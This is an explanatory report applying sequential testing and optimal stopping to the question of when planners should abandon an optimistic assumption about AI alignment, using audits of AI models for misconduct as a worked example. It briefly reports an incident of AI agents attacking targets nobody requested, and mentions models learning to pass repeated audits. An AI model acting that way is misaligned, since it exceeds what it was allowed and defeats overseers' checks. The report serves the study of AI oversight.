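# When to drop an optimistic assumption about AI alignment: sequential testing and optimal stopping as models

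## Relying on an assumption, and two ways to drop it at the wrong time

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to act as their developers and users intend, even when the systems become more capable than the people overseeing them. Nobody yet knows whether current or foreseeable methods will be enough. Companies and governments have to plan anyway, and many of their plans make sense only if alignment turns out to be manageable. Evidence about whether it is arrives gradually, some reassuring and some alarming. Planners should stop relying on the optimistic assumption once there is enough alarming evidence, but it is hard to say how much is enough.

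Statisticians have studied this kind of problem since the 1940s. In sequential testing, an observer decides after each observation whether the evidence so far is enough to draw a conclusion or whether to keep looking. Optimal stopping is the related problem of choosing when to act if both acting and waiting have drawbacks. Nobody developed either theory for AI, and the fit is far from perfect. Still, applying them requires planners to write down in advance what would count against the plan and how strongly, which they seldom do otherwise.

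### Acceptance and belief

People often base plans on claims they do not quite believe. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen explained how in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992). To believe a claim, for Cohen, is to be disposed to feel that it is true when the question comes up. To accept it is to adopt a policy of using it as a premise when deciding what to do or think. People can choose the policy even though they cannot choose the feeling at will. A defence lawyer, for example, can build a case on the client's innocence while privately doubting it.

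Michael Bratman, another philosopher, argued in the same year that what a person accepts can reasonably vary with the context, while what they believe should not. In one of his examples, someone is planning building work without knowing what it will cost. To decide whether to do the job all at once or in two stages, the planner assumes that every subcontract will come in at the top of its estimated range. If a friend proposed a bet on the final bill, the planner would name a lower figure. The evidence is the same in both cases, but running out of money halfway through is much worse than having some left over, so it is reasonable to budget on a figure one thinks is too high.

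A working assumption is a claim that a plan relies on, whether or not the planners believe it. When to drop it depends on both how likely it is to be true and how much damage would follow if it were false. Planners can therefore reasonably stop relying on a claim that they still think is more likely true than false.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023) is an unusually explicit example of planning without a settled belief. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, declined to take a strong stance on how hard alignment would be. It described three possible scenarios and its own role in each.

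In the optimistic scenarios, techniques that already existed are largely sufficient, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, and Constitutional AI, which trains it using a written set of principles. Anthropic's alignment work would then mostly speed up useful applications of AI, and it might turn to helping policymakers with the wider disruption. In the intermediate scenarios, catastrophe is a real possibility, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. Anthropic's job is then to find safe ways of training powerful systems and spread them. In the pessimistic scenarios, the problem is essentially unsolvable. Anthropic would then gather as much evidence as it could that safety techniques do not work, and sound the alarm so that the world's institutions could prevent the development of dangerous AI. For a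 "near-pessimistic" world, Anthropic suggested halting AI progress while safety research caught up.

In the same document, Anthropic also warned that signs of a pessimistic scenario might be sudden and hard to spot, and that such a world might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist. It therefore said it should always act as though it may still be in a pessimistic scenario unless it had "sufficient evidence that we are not", but gave no figure for how much evidence would be sufficient.

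Most plans depend on the optimistic assumption, H0, that present or foreseeable methods will keep advanced AI aligned. H0 is somewhat broader than Anthropic's optimistic scenario because it also holds in intermediate scenarios where researchers can already see roughly which methods will work. The pessimistic hypothesis, H1, is that those methods will fail for advanced AI. The boundary between H0 and H1 lies somewhere in the harder intermediate scenarios, and nobody can draw it exactly.

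Anthropic still had the 2023 text on its website in July 2026, with no note of revision. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has a different emphasis in his own writing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he wrote that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The two positions are compatible, since a company can think safe AI is possible and still guard against the alternative, but they put the burden of proof in different places. The 2023 rule keeps the bad case under consideration until evidence excludes it, whereas Amodei's sentence keeps the good case as the default until that belief changes. He doesn't specify how much evidence would change it.

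Other writing from inside the company shows how much relying on an assumption can differ from believing it. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic judged current models to be pretty well aligned, but thought there was still little evidence against alignment being a very hard problem, on the scale of the Apollo programme. A commenter on the post proposed that each aligned model could help to align a slightly more capable successor. Hubinger agreed that this was "the main hope/plan" and gave it "a reasonable chance" of working. This is a fairly candid example of acceptance in Cohen's sense.

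Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues for a narrower claim, about the company's existing models. For example, it argues that severe and pervasive undetected misalignment is "very unlikely" in them. Even a completely convincing argument of this sort would not settle H0, because H0 concerns systems that do not exist yet, and the report lists among its limitations that the relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

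### What a signpost leaves out

Military planners faced the general problem long before AI companies did. Around 1990, James Dewar and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research institute, developed a method called assumption-based planning for the US Army, whose assumptions were failing as the Soviet Union collapsed. The method starts from an existing plan and looks for assumptions that could make the plan fail if they turned out to be wrong.

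Dewar's 2002 book *Assumption-Based Planning* explains its vocabulary with the example of a dinner date. An assumption is load-bearing if the plan's success depends heavily on it, such as the assumption that the other person is free on Friday. It is also vulnerable if plausible events could overturn it, and this one is more vulnerable for a first date than for a spouse's birthday dinner. A signpost is an event or threshold that warns planners that a vulnerable assumption is broken or dangerously weak, such as a forecast of rain when the table is on the patio. Shaping actions help make an assumption come true, such as taking an unreliable car to the garage before the date. Hedging actions prepare for the assumption's failure, such as asking a neighbour whether their car is available.

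The optimistic assumption about alignment is plainly load-bearing, and few people would deny that it is vulnerable. Alignment research is mostly a shaping action. Signposts are easy to propose, such as an audit that catches a model in serious misconduct. It is harder to decide whether to drop the assumption when the signpost appears once, or in three audits out of forty.

Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) ran into this difficulty in *Assumption-Based Planning*, an earlier RAND report on the method. One assumption behind the Army's plans was that it would keep its primary role in maintaining global stability, which could fail if the United Nations took over as the world's policeman. A UN intervention in a new conflict would be a natural signpost. But Dewar and his colleagues conceded that one intervention would not be a clear indication, and that interventions in three of the next four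 conflicts would still be ambiguous. Some instances would be evidence for the change and others evidence against it, and "some judgment is necessary" to decide which collections of them amount to a clear sign.

Their advice on timing has the same gap. To decide whether an action can wait, the planner asks whether there will be warning that the assumption is failing, and whether the warning will leave enough time for the action to take effect. If there will be too little time, the action belongs in the near term. This is sensible, and it matters a great deal for AI, where some responses would take years to organise. But the advice treats warning as something that planners either have or lack. With a signpost, they know what to watch but still don't know how much of it they need to see, or how to weigh nineteen quiet months against one bad one.

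### What dropping an assumption can mean

A planner can drop a working assumption and still keep the plan. In an example that Dewar and colleagues retell, Royal Dutch/Shell was considering a multibillion-dollar natural gas platform in the North Atlantic, on the assumption that gas prices would stay high. Its planners saw that a thaw between the Soviet Union and the West could flood Europe with cheap Soviet gas. Shell hedged by making an extra effort to lower the platform's cost and by not buying other oil companies at premium prices. These steps made it less reliant on high gas prices, though it had not predicted that they would fall.

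Slowing down is another partial withdrawal. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) proposes slowing the improvement of AI capabilities, without halting training, so that safety work has time to keep up. Amodei said he was convinced by AI speeding up its own development and by an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He still believed that safe AI is possible, but he no longer assumed that safety work would keep pace by itself.

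Others want to go further on much the same evidence. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, called for a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, to allow time to negotiate an international slowdown. Even this pause is reversible, since Lifland would resume development at a slow pace if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race.

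Developers can also change what they research. Anthropic distinguished work on better training methods from work on testing whether those methods succeed, and expected to rely more on the testing if alignment proved harder. If alignment was nearly impossible, the testing would provide the argument for halting. An organisation might reasonably change its research in response to weak evidence but require much stronger evidence before pausing, so it need not drop the assumption at a single point.

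### The two mistakes

Whichever response the planners have in mind, they can get the timing wrong in two directions.

| | H0 is true: the methods will work | H1 is true: the methods will fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Planners keep relying on the optimistic assumption** | Correct | Dropping too late (type II error) |
| **Planners drop it** | Dropping too early (type I error) | Correct |

Alpha is the probability of dropping the assumption too early, given that it is true. Beta is the probability of wrongly settling on the assumption, given that it is false. Beta does not account for the harm of dropping a false assumption late. Planners who reach the correct conclusion after three years of hesitation have avoided the error that beta measures, but they have still relied on a false assumption for three years, which may be harmful enough in itself.

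In his lecture "The Will to Believe" (1896), William James argued that gaining truth and avoiding error are separate aims, and that people who care more about one will form different opinions from people who care more about the other. He was responding to W. K. Clifford, who held that it is always wrong to believe on insufficient evidence. James replied that a person can escape error entirely by believing nothing, but will then miss many truths. Planners can also be sure of avoiding one mistake, either by never dropping the optimistic assumption, which rules out dropping it too early, or by refusing to rely on it from the start, which rules out dropping it too late.

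By convention, H0 is the hypothesis that stands until evidence overturns it, and many researchers fix alpha at 5 percent and pay much less attention to beta. Applied to AI, that habit would protect the optimistic assumption just because it is labeled H0. Anthropic's 2023 rule instead leans against that assumption. The label is arbitrary, so planners have to choose both error rates on their merits.

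### Putting numbers on the evidence

Suppose an auditor examines a series of AI models, and each audit either finds serious misconduct or finds none. The probability that an audit finds misconduct is 2 percent if H0 is true and 10 percent if H1 is true. Whichever hypothesis is true, the audit results are independent of one another. This example is invented, and real audits are much messier.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of a result under H1 divided by its probability under H0, and it measures how strongly the result favours one hypothesis over the other. For a failed audit the ratio is 10/2, or 5. For a clean audit it is 90/98, or about 0.92, which is very slight evidence for the optimistic assumption. The ratios of independent results multiply, so it takes about nineteen clean audits to cancel one failure.

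To get from there to a probability, one needs a starting point. The prior probability is what the planner gives a hypothesis before seeing the evidence, and the posterior probability is what it becomes afterwards. The arithmetic is simplest in odds:

posterior odds of H1 = prior odds of H1 × likelihood ratio

A planner who starts with a 20 percent probability for H1 has odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. After one failed audit the odds are 0.25 × 5 = 1.25, and the probability is 1.25/2.25, or about 56 percent. A clean audit would have lowered the probability from 20 percent to a little under 19.

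Real estimates also move this way, though less tidily. In early 2024, Hubinger put the chance of catastrophic misalignment arising just from scaling up pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, at 5 to 10 percent. By late 2025 he had lowered it to 1 to 5 percent. Taking the middle of each range, the change corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 0.38, as if the evidence he saw in between was about two and a half times more probable in a world without that danger. His chief concern remained the danger from training models by reinforcement on long tasks in the real world, which he had put at 20 to 25 percent. Developers had done so little training of that kind that the evidence was barely relevant to it.

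Alpha and beta depend on the planner's rule for responding to audits. A simple rule is to drop the optimistic assumption at the first failed audit and settle on it after ten clean ones in a row. If H0 is true, the chance of at least one failure in ten is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, so alpha is about 18 percent. If H1 is true, the chance of ten clean audits is 0.9¹⁰, so beta is about 35 percent. A more cautious planner might require thirty clean audits, which lowers beta to about 4 percent but raises alpha to 45 percent.

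The longer version of the rule can also lead the planner to drop the optimistic assumption when the evidence as a whole favours it. This happens if the first twenty-nine audits are clean and the thirtieth fails, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.42 for the whole series. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test avoids this fault by updating the likelihood ratio after each audit and stopping only when it crosses an upper or a lower boundary.

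## Wald's sequential probability ratio test

During the Second World War, the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University worked on mathematical problems for the American war effort. W. Allen Wallis directed its research, and its members included Milton Friedman, Harold Hotelling, Leonard Savage and Abraham Wald (Conversable Economist, *Lessons from World War II Statisticians*, 2020). One problem came from the Navy, which wanted to know which of two projectile designs was better. Testers fired the designs in pairs and noted which did better in each round. The standard advice was to fix the number of rounds beforehand, say at 1,000, and to call a design superior if it won more than 53 percent of them.

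Captain Garret Schuyler complained to Wallis that this could be wasteful. An experienced ordnance officer might see after a few hundred rounds that one design was obviously worse, but the plan required the testers to finish. According to QuantEcon's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*, which quotes Friedman's memoir, Friedman and Wallis worked on the question for a while, did not completely solve it, and took it to Wald. Wald published his solution in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* in June 1945.

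Schuyler's officer has an advantage over the fixed plan, but the more often people check whether the results look decisive, the more likely they are to be mistaken by chance. Wald's rule lets the observer check after every round while keeping both error rates close to levels chosen in advance.

### The rule

The rule tracks the likelihood ratio of all the evidence so far. For independent observations, this is the product of their individual likelihood ratios, so adding logarithms is easier. The planner starts with a total of zero and adds the natural logarithm of each new observation's likelihood ratio. The total has two boundaries, ln A above zero and ln B below it.

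- If the total is at or above ln A, stop and drop H0.
- If the total is at or below ln B, stop and settle on H0.
- Otherwise, make another observation.

In the audit example, a failed audit adds 1.609 to the total and a clean one subtracts 0.085. Twenty-nine clean audits followed by a failure leave the total at −0.86, so under Wald's rule the planner keeps auditing.

### Where the boundaries come from

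The planner chooses alpha and beta, and these fix A and B. To see how, take all the possible series of audits that end at the upper boundary. Each has a likelihood ratio of at least A, which means that it is at least A times as probable under H1 as under H0. The same must then hold for all these series taken together. Their combined probability under H1 is 1 − beta, the chance of correctly dropping a false assumption, and their combined probability under H0 is alpha. Therefore

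1 − beta ≥ A × alpha, so A ≤ (1 − beta)/alpha

The series that end at the lower boundary are at most B times as probable under H1 as under H0. Their combined probabilities are beta under H1 and 1 − alpha under H0, which gives

beta ≤ B × (1 − alpha), so B ≥ beta/(1 − alpha)

This reasoning requires that every series eventually ends. The lecture notes *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003) prove that this happens with probability 1, because the chance of still being undecided after n observations shrinks at least geometrically as n grows.

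Wald recommended treating both inequalities as equations:

A = (1 − beta)/alpha and B = beta/(1 − alpha)

A planner might tolerate a 10 percent chance of dropping a true assumption but only a 1 percent chance of settling on a false one. Whether those figures are sensible depends on how much harm each mistake would do. With them, A is 0.99/0.10, or 9.9, and B is 0.01/0.90, or about 1/90, so the boundaries for the running total are ln A = 2.29 and ln B = −4.50.

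The equations would be exact if the total always landed on a boundary. The lecture notes describe a case where it does, in which every observation multiplies or divides the likelihood ratio by some number t and both boundaries are whole powers of t. Usually the total jumps past the boundary, which statisticians call overshoot. Two failed audits in a row take the planner's total from zero to 3.22, past the boundary at 2.29, so the likelihood ratio at stopping is 25 when 9.9 would have been enough.

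Overshoot mostly makes the test more cautious than the planner asked for. Summing over all possible series in the audit example gives a true alpha of about 5.8 percent, against a target of 10 percent. The true beta is about 1.03 percent, slightly above its target of 1 percent, because clean audits lower the total in such small steps that it hardly overshoots the lower boundary. The inequalities allow this excess but cap beta at B, or 1.1 percent.

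Wald argued that the approximate boundaries could not appreciably raise either error rate, and that their only drawback was that the test might need more observations. QuantEcon checked this with 20,000 simulated tests in which each observation was very informative. The simulated error rates were 1.2 percent for alpha and 2.2 percent for beta, compared with targets of 5 and 10 percent.

### The audit example

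A single failed audit cannot end reliance on the optimistic assumption, because it adds only 1.609 to the total and the boundary is 2.29. Two failures add 3.219, which is enough to reach the boundary if there have been no more than ten clean audits. The planner therefore drops the assumption if the second failure comes within the first twelve audits. If it comes at the thirteenth, the total is 2.28 and auditing continues.

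If every audit is clean, the planner accepts the assumption after 53 audits, because 4.50/0.085 is a little under 53. The planner could write the whole rule in a small table before the first audit.

| Failures so far | Drop the assumption if the latest failure came by audit | Settle on the assumption at audit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 53 |
| 1 | never | 73 |
| 2 | 12 | 93 |
| 3 | 32 | 113 |
| 4 | 52 | 133 |

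Each further failure delays settling by twenty audits, counting the failed one and the nineteen clean ones needed to cancel it. RAND's planners lacked this kind of instruction for their signposts.

The imbalance between two failures and 53 clean audits comes mostly from the evidence itself. Serious misconduct is rare under both hypotheses, so an auditor expects a clean result either way and learns little from getting one. The rest is a bias towards alarm, which comes from the planner's choice of a much smaller beta than alpha.

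Alpha can also be mistaken for the probability that a decision to drop the assumption was wrong. That probability depends on the prior as well as on alpha. With the earlier prior of 20 percent for H1, a total exactly at the upper boundary corresponds to odds of 0.25 × 9.9, or a 71 percent probability that the methods will fail. Overshoot usually raises this probability. Averaged over all the series that end in dropping the assumption, the chance that it was true is about 19 percent, more than three times the true alpha. With the same prior, the probability of H1 at the lower boundary is about 0.3 percent.

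### How long the test takes

Schuyler wanted to save ammunition, so the expected number of observations matters as much as the error rates. One can estimate it from the drift, the average amount by which the total moves per audit. If H1 is true, one audit in ten fails, and the drift is

0.10 × 1.609 − 0.90 × 0.085 = +0.084

If H0 is true, one in fifty fails, and the drift is

0.02 × 1.609 − 0.98 × 0.085 = −0.051

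By Wald's identity, the expected total at the end of the test equals the drift times the expected number of audits. This is obvious if the number of audits is fixed in advance, but it also holds if the observer decides when to stop based on the results so far, as long as the observer cannot look ahead.

If we ignore overshoot, the total ends at either 2.29 or −4.50. If H1 is true, it ends at the upper boundary 99 percent of the time, so its expected value is 0.99 × 2.29 − 0.01 × 4.50 = 2.22. Dividing by the drift of 0.084 gives about 26 audits. If H0 is true, the expected total is 0.10 × 2.29 − 0.90 × 4.50 = −3.82, and dividing by the drift of −0.051 gives about 75 audits.

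Both figures are too low because they ignore overshoot. The exact averages are about 34 audits under H1 and 80 under H0. The correction is larger under H1 because the jumps past the upper boundary are large. Wald's approximations are still good enough for comparing choices of alpha and beta.

A planner who fixed the number of audits beforehand would need at least 113 to meet the same two targets, and would drop the assumption if five or more failed. Wald's rule therefore requires about 30 percent fewer audits on average if the assumption is true, and about 70 percent fewer if it is false. The second reduction is more valuable because each additional audit prolongs the planner's reliance on a false assumption. If H1 is true, the planner has a 34 percent chance of dropping the assumption by the twelfth audit and a 66 percent chance of dropping it by the thirty-second.

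At one audit a month, 26 audits still take more than two years, and 75 take more than six. The next table uses Wald's approximations to show how much the planner can shorten these waits by accepting more errors.

| Alpha | Beta | ln A and ln B | Failures that end reliance soonest | Clean audits in a row to settle | Expected audits if H1 is true | Expected audits if H0 is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
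| 10% | 1% | 2.29, −4.50 | 2 within 12 audits | 53 | 26 | 75 |
| 5% | 1% | 2.99, −4.55 | 2 within 4 audits | 54 | 35 | 81 |
| 1% | 1% | 4.60, −4.60 | 3 within 5 audits | 54 | 53 | 88 |
| 10% | 10% | 2.20, −2.20 | 2 within 13 audits | 26 | 21 | 34 |
| 10% | 0.1% | 2.30, −6.80 | 2 within 12 audits | 80 | 27 | 115 |

Alpha mainly determines how long the planner takes to drop a false assumption. Cutting it from 10 percent to 1 percent doubles that time, from 26 audits to 53, and hardly changes how many clean audits the planner needs before accepting the assumption. Beta mainly determines how long the planner takes to accept a true assumption. Cutting it from 1 percent to 0.1 percent adds forty audits to the wait if the assumption is true, and only one if it is false. So a planner who insists on very strong evidence before giving up the optimistic assumption will rely on the methods for longer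 if they fail. Insisting on very strong reassurance before accepting it causes delay mainly if the methods work.

The gap between the hypotheses affects the length of the test even more than the error rates do. If H1 implied a failure rate of 4 percent instead of 10, a failed audit would only double the odds, and the original targets would require about 280 audits under H1 and 600 under H0. In QuantEcon's simulations, tests also take longer when the two distributions are closer together. Adjusting the boundaries cannot make up for audits whose results would be much the same whether or not alignment methods were going to fail.

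### The Wald–Wolfowitz theorem

Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (1948) that Wald's test requires the fewest observations on average for its error probabilities. If another test of the same two hypotheses has error probabilities no higher than Wald's, both for H0 and for H1, then it requires at least as many observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true.

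The last part is surprisingly strong, because it means a planner cannot shorten the test under H1, even by accepting a longer one under H0, unless an error probability rises. Skibinsky's *Notes on the Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (1963) set out to repair some gaps in the original proof. One step, for instance, relied on the test being certain to end, and the natural way to show this relied on that same step. Skibinsky's version also holds against every possible competing rule.

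The theorem has two conditions. First, each hypothesis must specify the exact probability of every possible observation. The hypotheses "2 percent" and "10 percent" do this, but "alignment will prove hard" does not. Second, the observations must be independent and identically distributed, so that under each hypothesis every audit has the same chance of failing, regardless of the other audits' results.

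Real audits would fall far short of the second condition. Developers often build a new model from the previous one, and the new model may well inherit its flaws. If two failures have the same cause, the auditor learns almost nothing new from the second, and the likelihood ratio stays near 5 while the planner calculates it as 25. The planner then drops the assumption based on what is effectively a single failure. Clean audits can mislead in the same way if the auditor keeps repeating a test that all the models have learned to pass.

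The first condition matters when the truth lies between the hypotheses. At a failure rate of about 5 percent, the total has no tendency to drift toward either boundary, so chance determines which one the planner reaches. The test still ends, and its conclusion looks as firm as any other. Methods exist for hypotheses without exact numbers, but they lose some of the efficiency that the theorem establishes.

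Even when both conditions are met, the theorem applies only to the average number of audits. If H0 is true, about 11 percent of series are still undecided after 113 audits, the number the fixed plan requires. A planner with a hard deadline might reasonably prefer the fixed plan, or might end Wald's test at a set maximum number of audits and accept slightly different error rates.

The comparison is also with tests that match the error rates Wald's test actually achieves, which in the audit example means an alpha of 5.8 percent. A planner who accepts 10 percent could lower the upper boundary a little and finish sooner.

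The theorem is about minimising the number of observations, which is the right aim if observations are the main expense, as they were for the Navy. It does not cover what else happens during testing. Another year of AI development may make AI more dangerous, whereas shells do not become more dangerous as more of them are test-fired.

### When the test would have caught Harold Shipman

Harold Shipman was an English family doctor who murdered more than 200 of his patients, mostly older women, before his arrest in 1998. The public inquiry into his crimes examined whether monitoring death rates could have caught him earlier. Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003), in *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, applied Wald's test to the records of his patients aged 65 and over between 1979 and 1997. "Risk-adjusted" means they compared the deaths with the number expected for patients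 of that kind. They found that the test could have raised an alarm in 1985 or in 1997, depending on the data source and which doctors they compared him with.

The same study also applied the test to heart surgery on babies at the Bristol Royal Infirmary and to a team of adult heart surgeons in London. In the Bristol case, where the data ran to 1995, the test could have signalled once the national register of cardiac surgery for 1991 was published. The London team's results did not differ significantly from those expected.

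The test needs an exact alternative hypothesis, and for Shipman the natural choice was a death rate twice that of his colleagues. If deaths follow the usual model for rare, independent events, the running total is then

0.693 × deaths observed − deaths expected

where 0.693 is the logarithm of 2. By 1979, after three years of records, Shipman had signed 40 death certificates for older patients who died at home or in his practice, and the expected number was 25.3. The total was 2.4, already past the upper boundary of 2.29 in the audit example. By 1984 the figures were 105 and 59.2, and the total was 13.6.

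The earlier date would have been useless in practice because nobody had a reason to watch Shipman in particular. A health service would have had to watch all of its roughly 25,000 family doctors, and with alpha at 10 percent it could eventually have accused up to 2,500 innocent ones. To keep the chance of any false accusation to about 5 percent, it would need an alpha of 0.05/25,000, or 1 in 500,000, for each doctor. That raises the upper boundary to 13.1, which Shipman's total passed in 1984, around the earlier of the study's two dates. The boundary rises only with the logarithm of the number of doctors, so watching 25,000 of them required about six times as much evidence as watching one. Gathering the extra evidence on Shipman took about five years, during which he went on killing.

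AI regulators would face the same trade-off if they audited many developers. A regulator that runs the audit test separately on a hundred developers, and wants at most a 10 percent chance of wrongly flagging any of them, needs an alpha of 0.1 percent for each. The upper boundary becomes 6.9, a developer must fail at least five audits before the regulator flags it, and the expected time to catch a developer whose models fail 10 percent of the time rises from 26 audits to 80. A planner who watches a hundred signposts for a single assumption is in much the same position if any one of them is enough to make the planner drop it.

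Raising the boundaries reduces only the false alarms caused by chance, and many unusual death rates have other causes. In *Shipman's statistical legacy* (2004), David Spiegelhalter and Nicky Best describe a trial of a closely related method on 1,009 family doctors, using data from 1993 to 1999. Death rates varied more than thirtyfold between doctors even after adjustment for patients' ages, so the researchers had to allow for differences that their data did not explain. Twelve doctors, including Shipman, still crossed the alarm threshold. A large share of the other eleven's patients had died in care homes, which probably explained their high death rates. Spiegelhalter and Best concluded that such monitoring was feasible with good data, but only as a screening tool to direct further investigation. They also pointed out that Shipman was detectable in 1985 "only theoretically", because nobody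 was collecting death rates by doctor.

Evidence submitted to the Thirlwall Inquiry, a later British inquiry into events at a hospital's neonatal unit, estimates that the same trial would have produced a signal about 18 months before anyone raised concerns about Shipman, but notes that the signal alone would not have shown that he was a murderer. An auditor of AI models who reaches the upper boundary is in a similar position. The failures are too frequent for the 2 percent hypothesis, but the cause might be a badly designed audit or one careless developer, and neither would mean that alignment methods will fail.

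## Turning the costs of each mistake into a threshold

Wald's test takes alpha and beta as given. The audit example used 10 percent and 1 percent, but the mathematics works equally well with other figures. To choose alpha and beta sensibly, planners have to say how bad each mistake would be.

Let K be the loss from dropping the optimistic assumption when it is true, and M the loss from keeping it when it is false. Each loss is how much worse the mistake is than the right decision in the same circumstances, so a correct decision has a loss of zero. K and M are hard to estimate for AI, and the values below are only illustrations.

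### When no more evidence is coming

Suppose the planners must decide now, and let p be their probability for H1. If they keep the assumption, their expected loss is pM. If they drop it, their expected loss is (1 − p)K. Dropping is at least as good when

pM ≥ (1 − p)K, which means p ≥ K/(K + M)

| M/K | Drop the assumption once the probability of H1 reaches |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 9.1% |
| 50 | 2.0% |

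A planner who thinks that keeping a false assumption is fifty times as bad as dropping a true one should therefore stop relying on an assumption even when 98 percent confident that it is true. Bratman's builder likewise budgets on a high figure because underestimating the cost would be worse than overestimating it.

The formula can also be used to infer a cost ratio from a decision. Planners who rely on the optimistic assumption while giving H1 a 20 percent probability, and who expect no more evidence, are acting as if M were at most four times K. If they think the true ratio is much higher, they should change either their plan or their stated probability.

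Juries face a similar calculation. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13 Kaplan, “Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process”* describes the legal scholar John Kaplan's argument that expected utility should guide verdicts. If convicting an innocent defendant is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a jury should convict only if the probability of guilt is above about 91 percent. The objection that jurors should simply try to find the truth has less force for planners, who have to rely on some assumption whether or not they have found the truth.

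### The option of looking again

Planners can often wait for another audit instead of deciding now. Suppose each audit costs c, in the same units as K and M. *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems* (Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick, 1949) studies the general problem of choosing at each stage between acting and gathering more information. It gives explicit solutions for the case with two possible actions and a constant cost per observation. Its method of reasoning backwards from later decisions to earlier ones anticipated the dynamic programming that Richard Bellman developed in the 1950s, as QuantEcon's *A Bayesian Formulation of Friedman and Wald’s Problem* explains.

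In Bellman's notation, let J(p) be the expected loss of a planner who currently gives H1 probability p and makes the best possible decisions from now on. Then

J(p) = min{ pM, (1 − p)K, c + E[J(p′)] }

The three terms are the expected losses from keeping the assumption, dropping it and ordering another audit. In the third, p′ is the probability of H1 after that audit, and E averages over the possible results. If p is 20 percent, the next audit has a 3.6 percent chance of failing, so the third term is c + 0.036 × J(0.556) + 0.964 × J(0.187), using the posterior probabilities from the earlier example. Because J appears on both sides of the equation, the planner starts with a rough guess for J and recalculates it until it stops changing.

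The solution always has two cut-offs on p. The planner settles on the assumption when p is below the lower cut-off, drops it when p is above the upper one, and orders another audit when p is in the waiting region between them.

A graph of expected loss against p shows why. Keeping the assumption gives a straight line that rises from zero, dropping it gives one that falls to zero, and the two cross at K/(K + M). Any fixed plan for further audits also gives a straight line, because its expected loss is a weighted average of its losses under H0 and H1. The planner can pick the best plan for each value of p, so the curve for observing again follows the lowest of these lines, which makes it an arch. At either end of the graph the planner already knows the truth and another audit would only add c to the loss, so the arch starts and finishes above the lower of the two stopping lines. An arch that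 starts above a straight line can cross it only once, which leaves one cut-off on each side. *Proof of optimality of the SPRT* (2003) gives the full argument, which requires that there be only two hypotheses and that every observation add the same loss. In *Bayes Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems* (1950), Wald and Wolfowitz traced their 1948 proof to a closely related property of such problems.

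If audits are too expensive, the whole arch lies above the point where the lines cross, so there is no waiting region and both cut-offs equal K/(K + M). QuantEcon shows that this happens when an observation costs at least as much as the most that a single observation can reduce expected loss. In the audit example, that maximum reduction is 0.08 × KM/(K + M), where 0.08 is the gap between the two failure rates. With M = 50K, an audit that costs more than 7.8 percent of K is not worth ordering, whatever the planner believes.

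QuantEcon also calculated how the cut-offs change with the losses from mistakes, in an example where observations are much more informative and each observation adds 1.25 to the total loss. The table gives the results in this report's notation, with error rates from 20,000 simulated tests under each hypothesis.

| K | M | Lower cut-off | K/(K + M) | Upper cut-off | Alpha | Beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
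| 25 | 25 | 25.6% | 50% | 79.4% | 17.6% | 9.5% |
| 25 | 50 | 11.6% | 33% | 77.4% | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| 50 | 25 | 30.2% | 67% | 89.9% | 7.0% | 13.6% |

Doubling M more than halves the lower cut-off but barely changes the upper one. A planner who fears keeping a false assumption should therefore mainly require more evidence before accepting it, and drop it only slightly sooner. Doubling K mainly raises the upper cut-off. In both cases the test takes longer on average, because higher stakes make information more valuable.

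A higher cost per observation brings the cut-offs closer together. When QuantEcon doubled the cost, with equal losses for the two mistakes, the average number of observations fell from 3.34 to 1.49 and the expected loss rose from 7.56 to 10.42. As the cost approaches zero, the cut-offs approach 0 and 100 percent, because a planner with free and harmless audits has no reason to risk a mistake.

The cut-offs do not depend on how many audits the planner has already paid for, because that money is gone and only the next audit's cost and likely benefit matter. For any given prior, fixed cut-offs on the posterior probability are equivalent to fixed boundaries on the likelihood ratio, so the solution is Wald's test.

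### What losses would justify Wald's boundaries

Conversely, every version of Wald's test with one boundary on each side of the starting point is the best rule for some combination of prior, losses and observation cost. Planners who choose alpha and beta directly are therefore making an implicit judgement about losses, though working out what it is takes some effort.

Suppose planners with a 5 percent prior for H1 use the audit example's boundaries. Their prior odds are 0.053, and reaching the upper boundary multiplies them by 9.9. The planners therefore wait until the probability of H1 reaches about 34 percent before they drop the optimistic assumption. Many people would find that threshold alarmingly high for a claim about catastrophic failure.

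If no more evidence were coming, waiting until 34 percent would make sense only if M were about 1.9 times K. When further audits are possible, solving the Bellman equation for the losses that make both boundaries optimal gives an M of roughly 230 times K, with each audit costing about 0.65 percent of K. So planners who think keeping a false assumption is more than two hundred times worse than dropping a true one can still reasonably wait until 34 percent, provided that audits are cheap and nothing bad happens between them.

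The result depends mostly on that proviso, because in this model the planner suffers the loss M only by finally settling on a false assumption, and each undecided month adds the same loss whichever hypothesis is true. If the audits were cancelled, the same planners with the same losses would have to drop the assumption once the probability that it is false exceeded 0.4 percent. They can tolerate a higher probability only because they expect more evidence, so a plan that cites future audits as a reason to keep relying on the assumption should also specify what happens if those audits do not take place.

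The M implied by the boundaries also depends on the prior. With a 20 percent prior, the same boundaries correspond to an M of only about 38 times K. So an outsider who knows a developer's alpha and beta cannot tell how seriously the developer takes either mistake without also knowing how likely it initially thought failure was.

### When the assumption was never worth adopting

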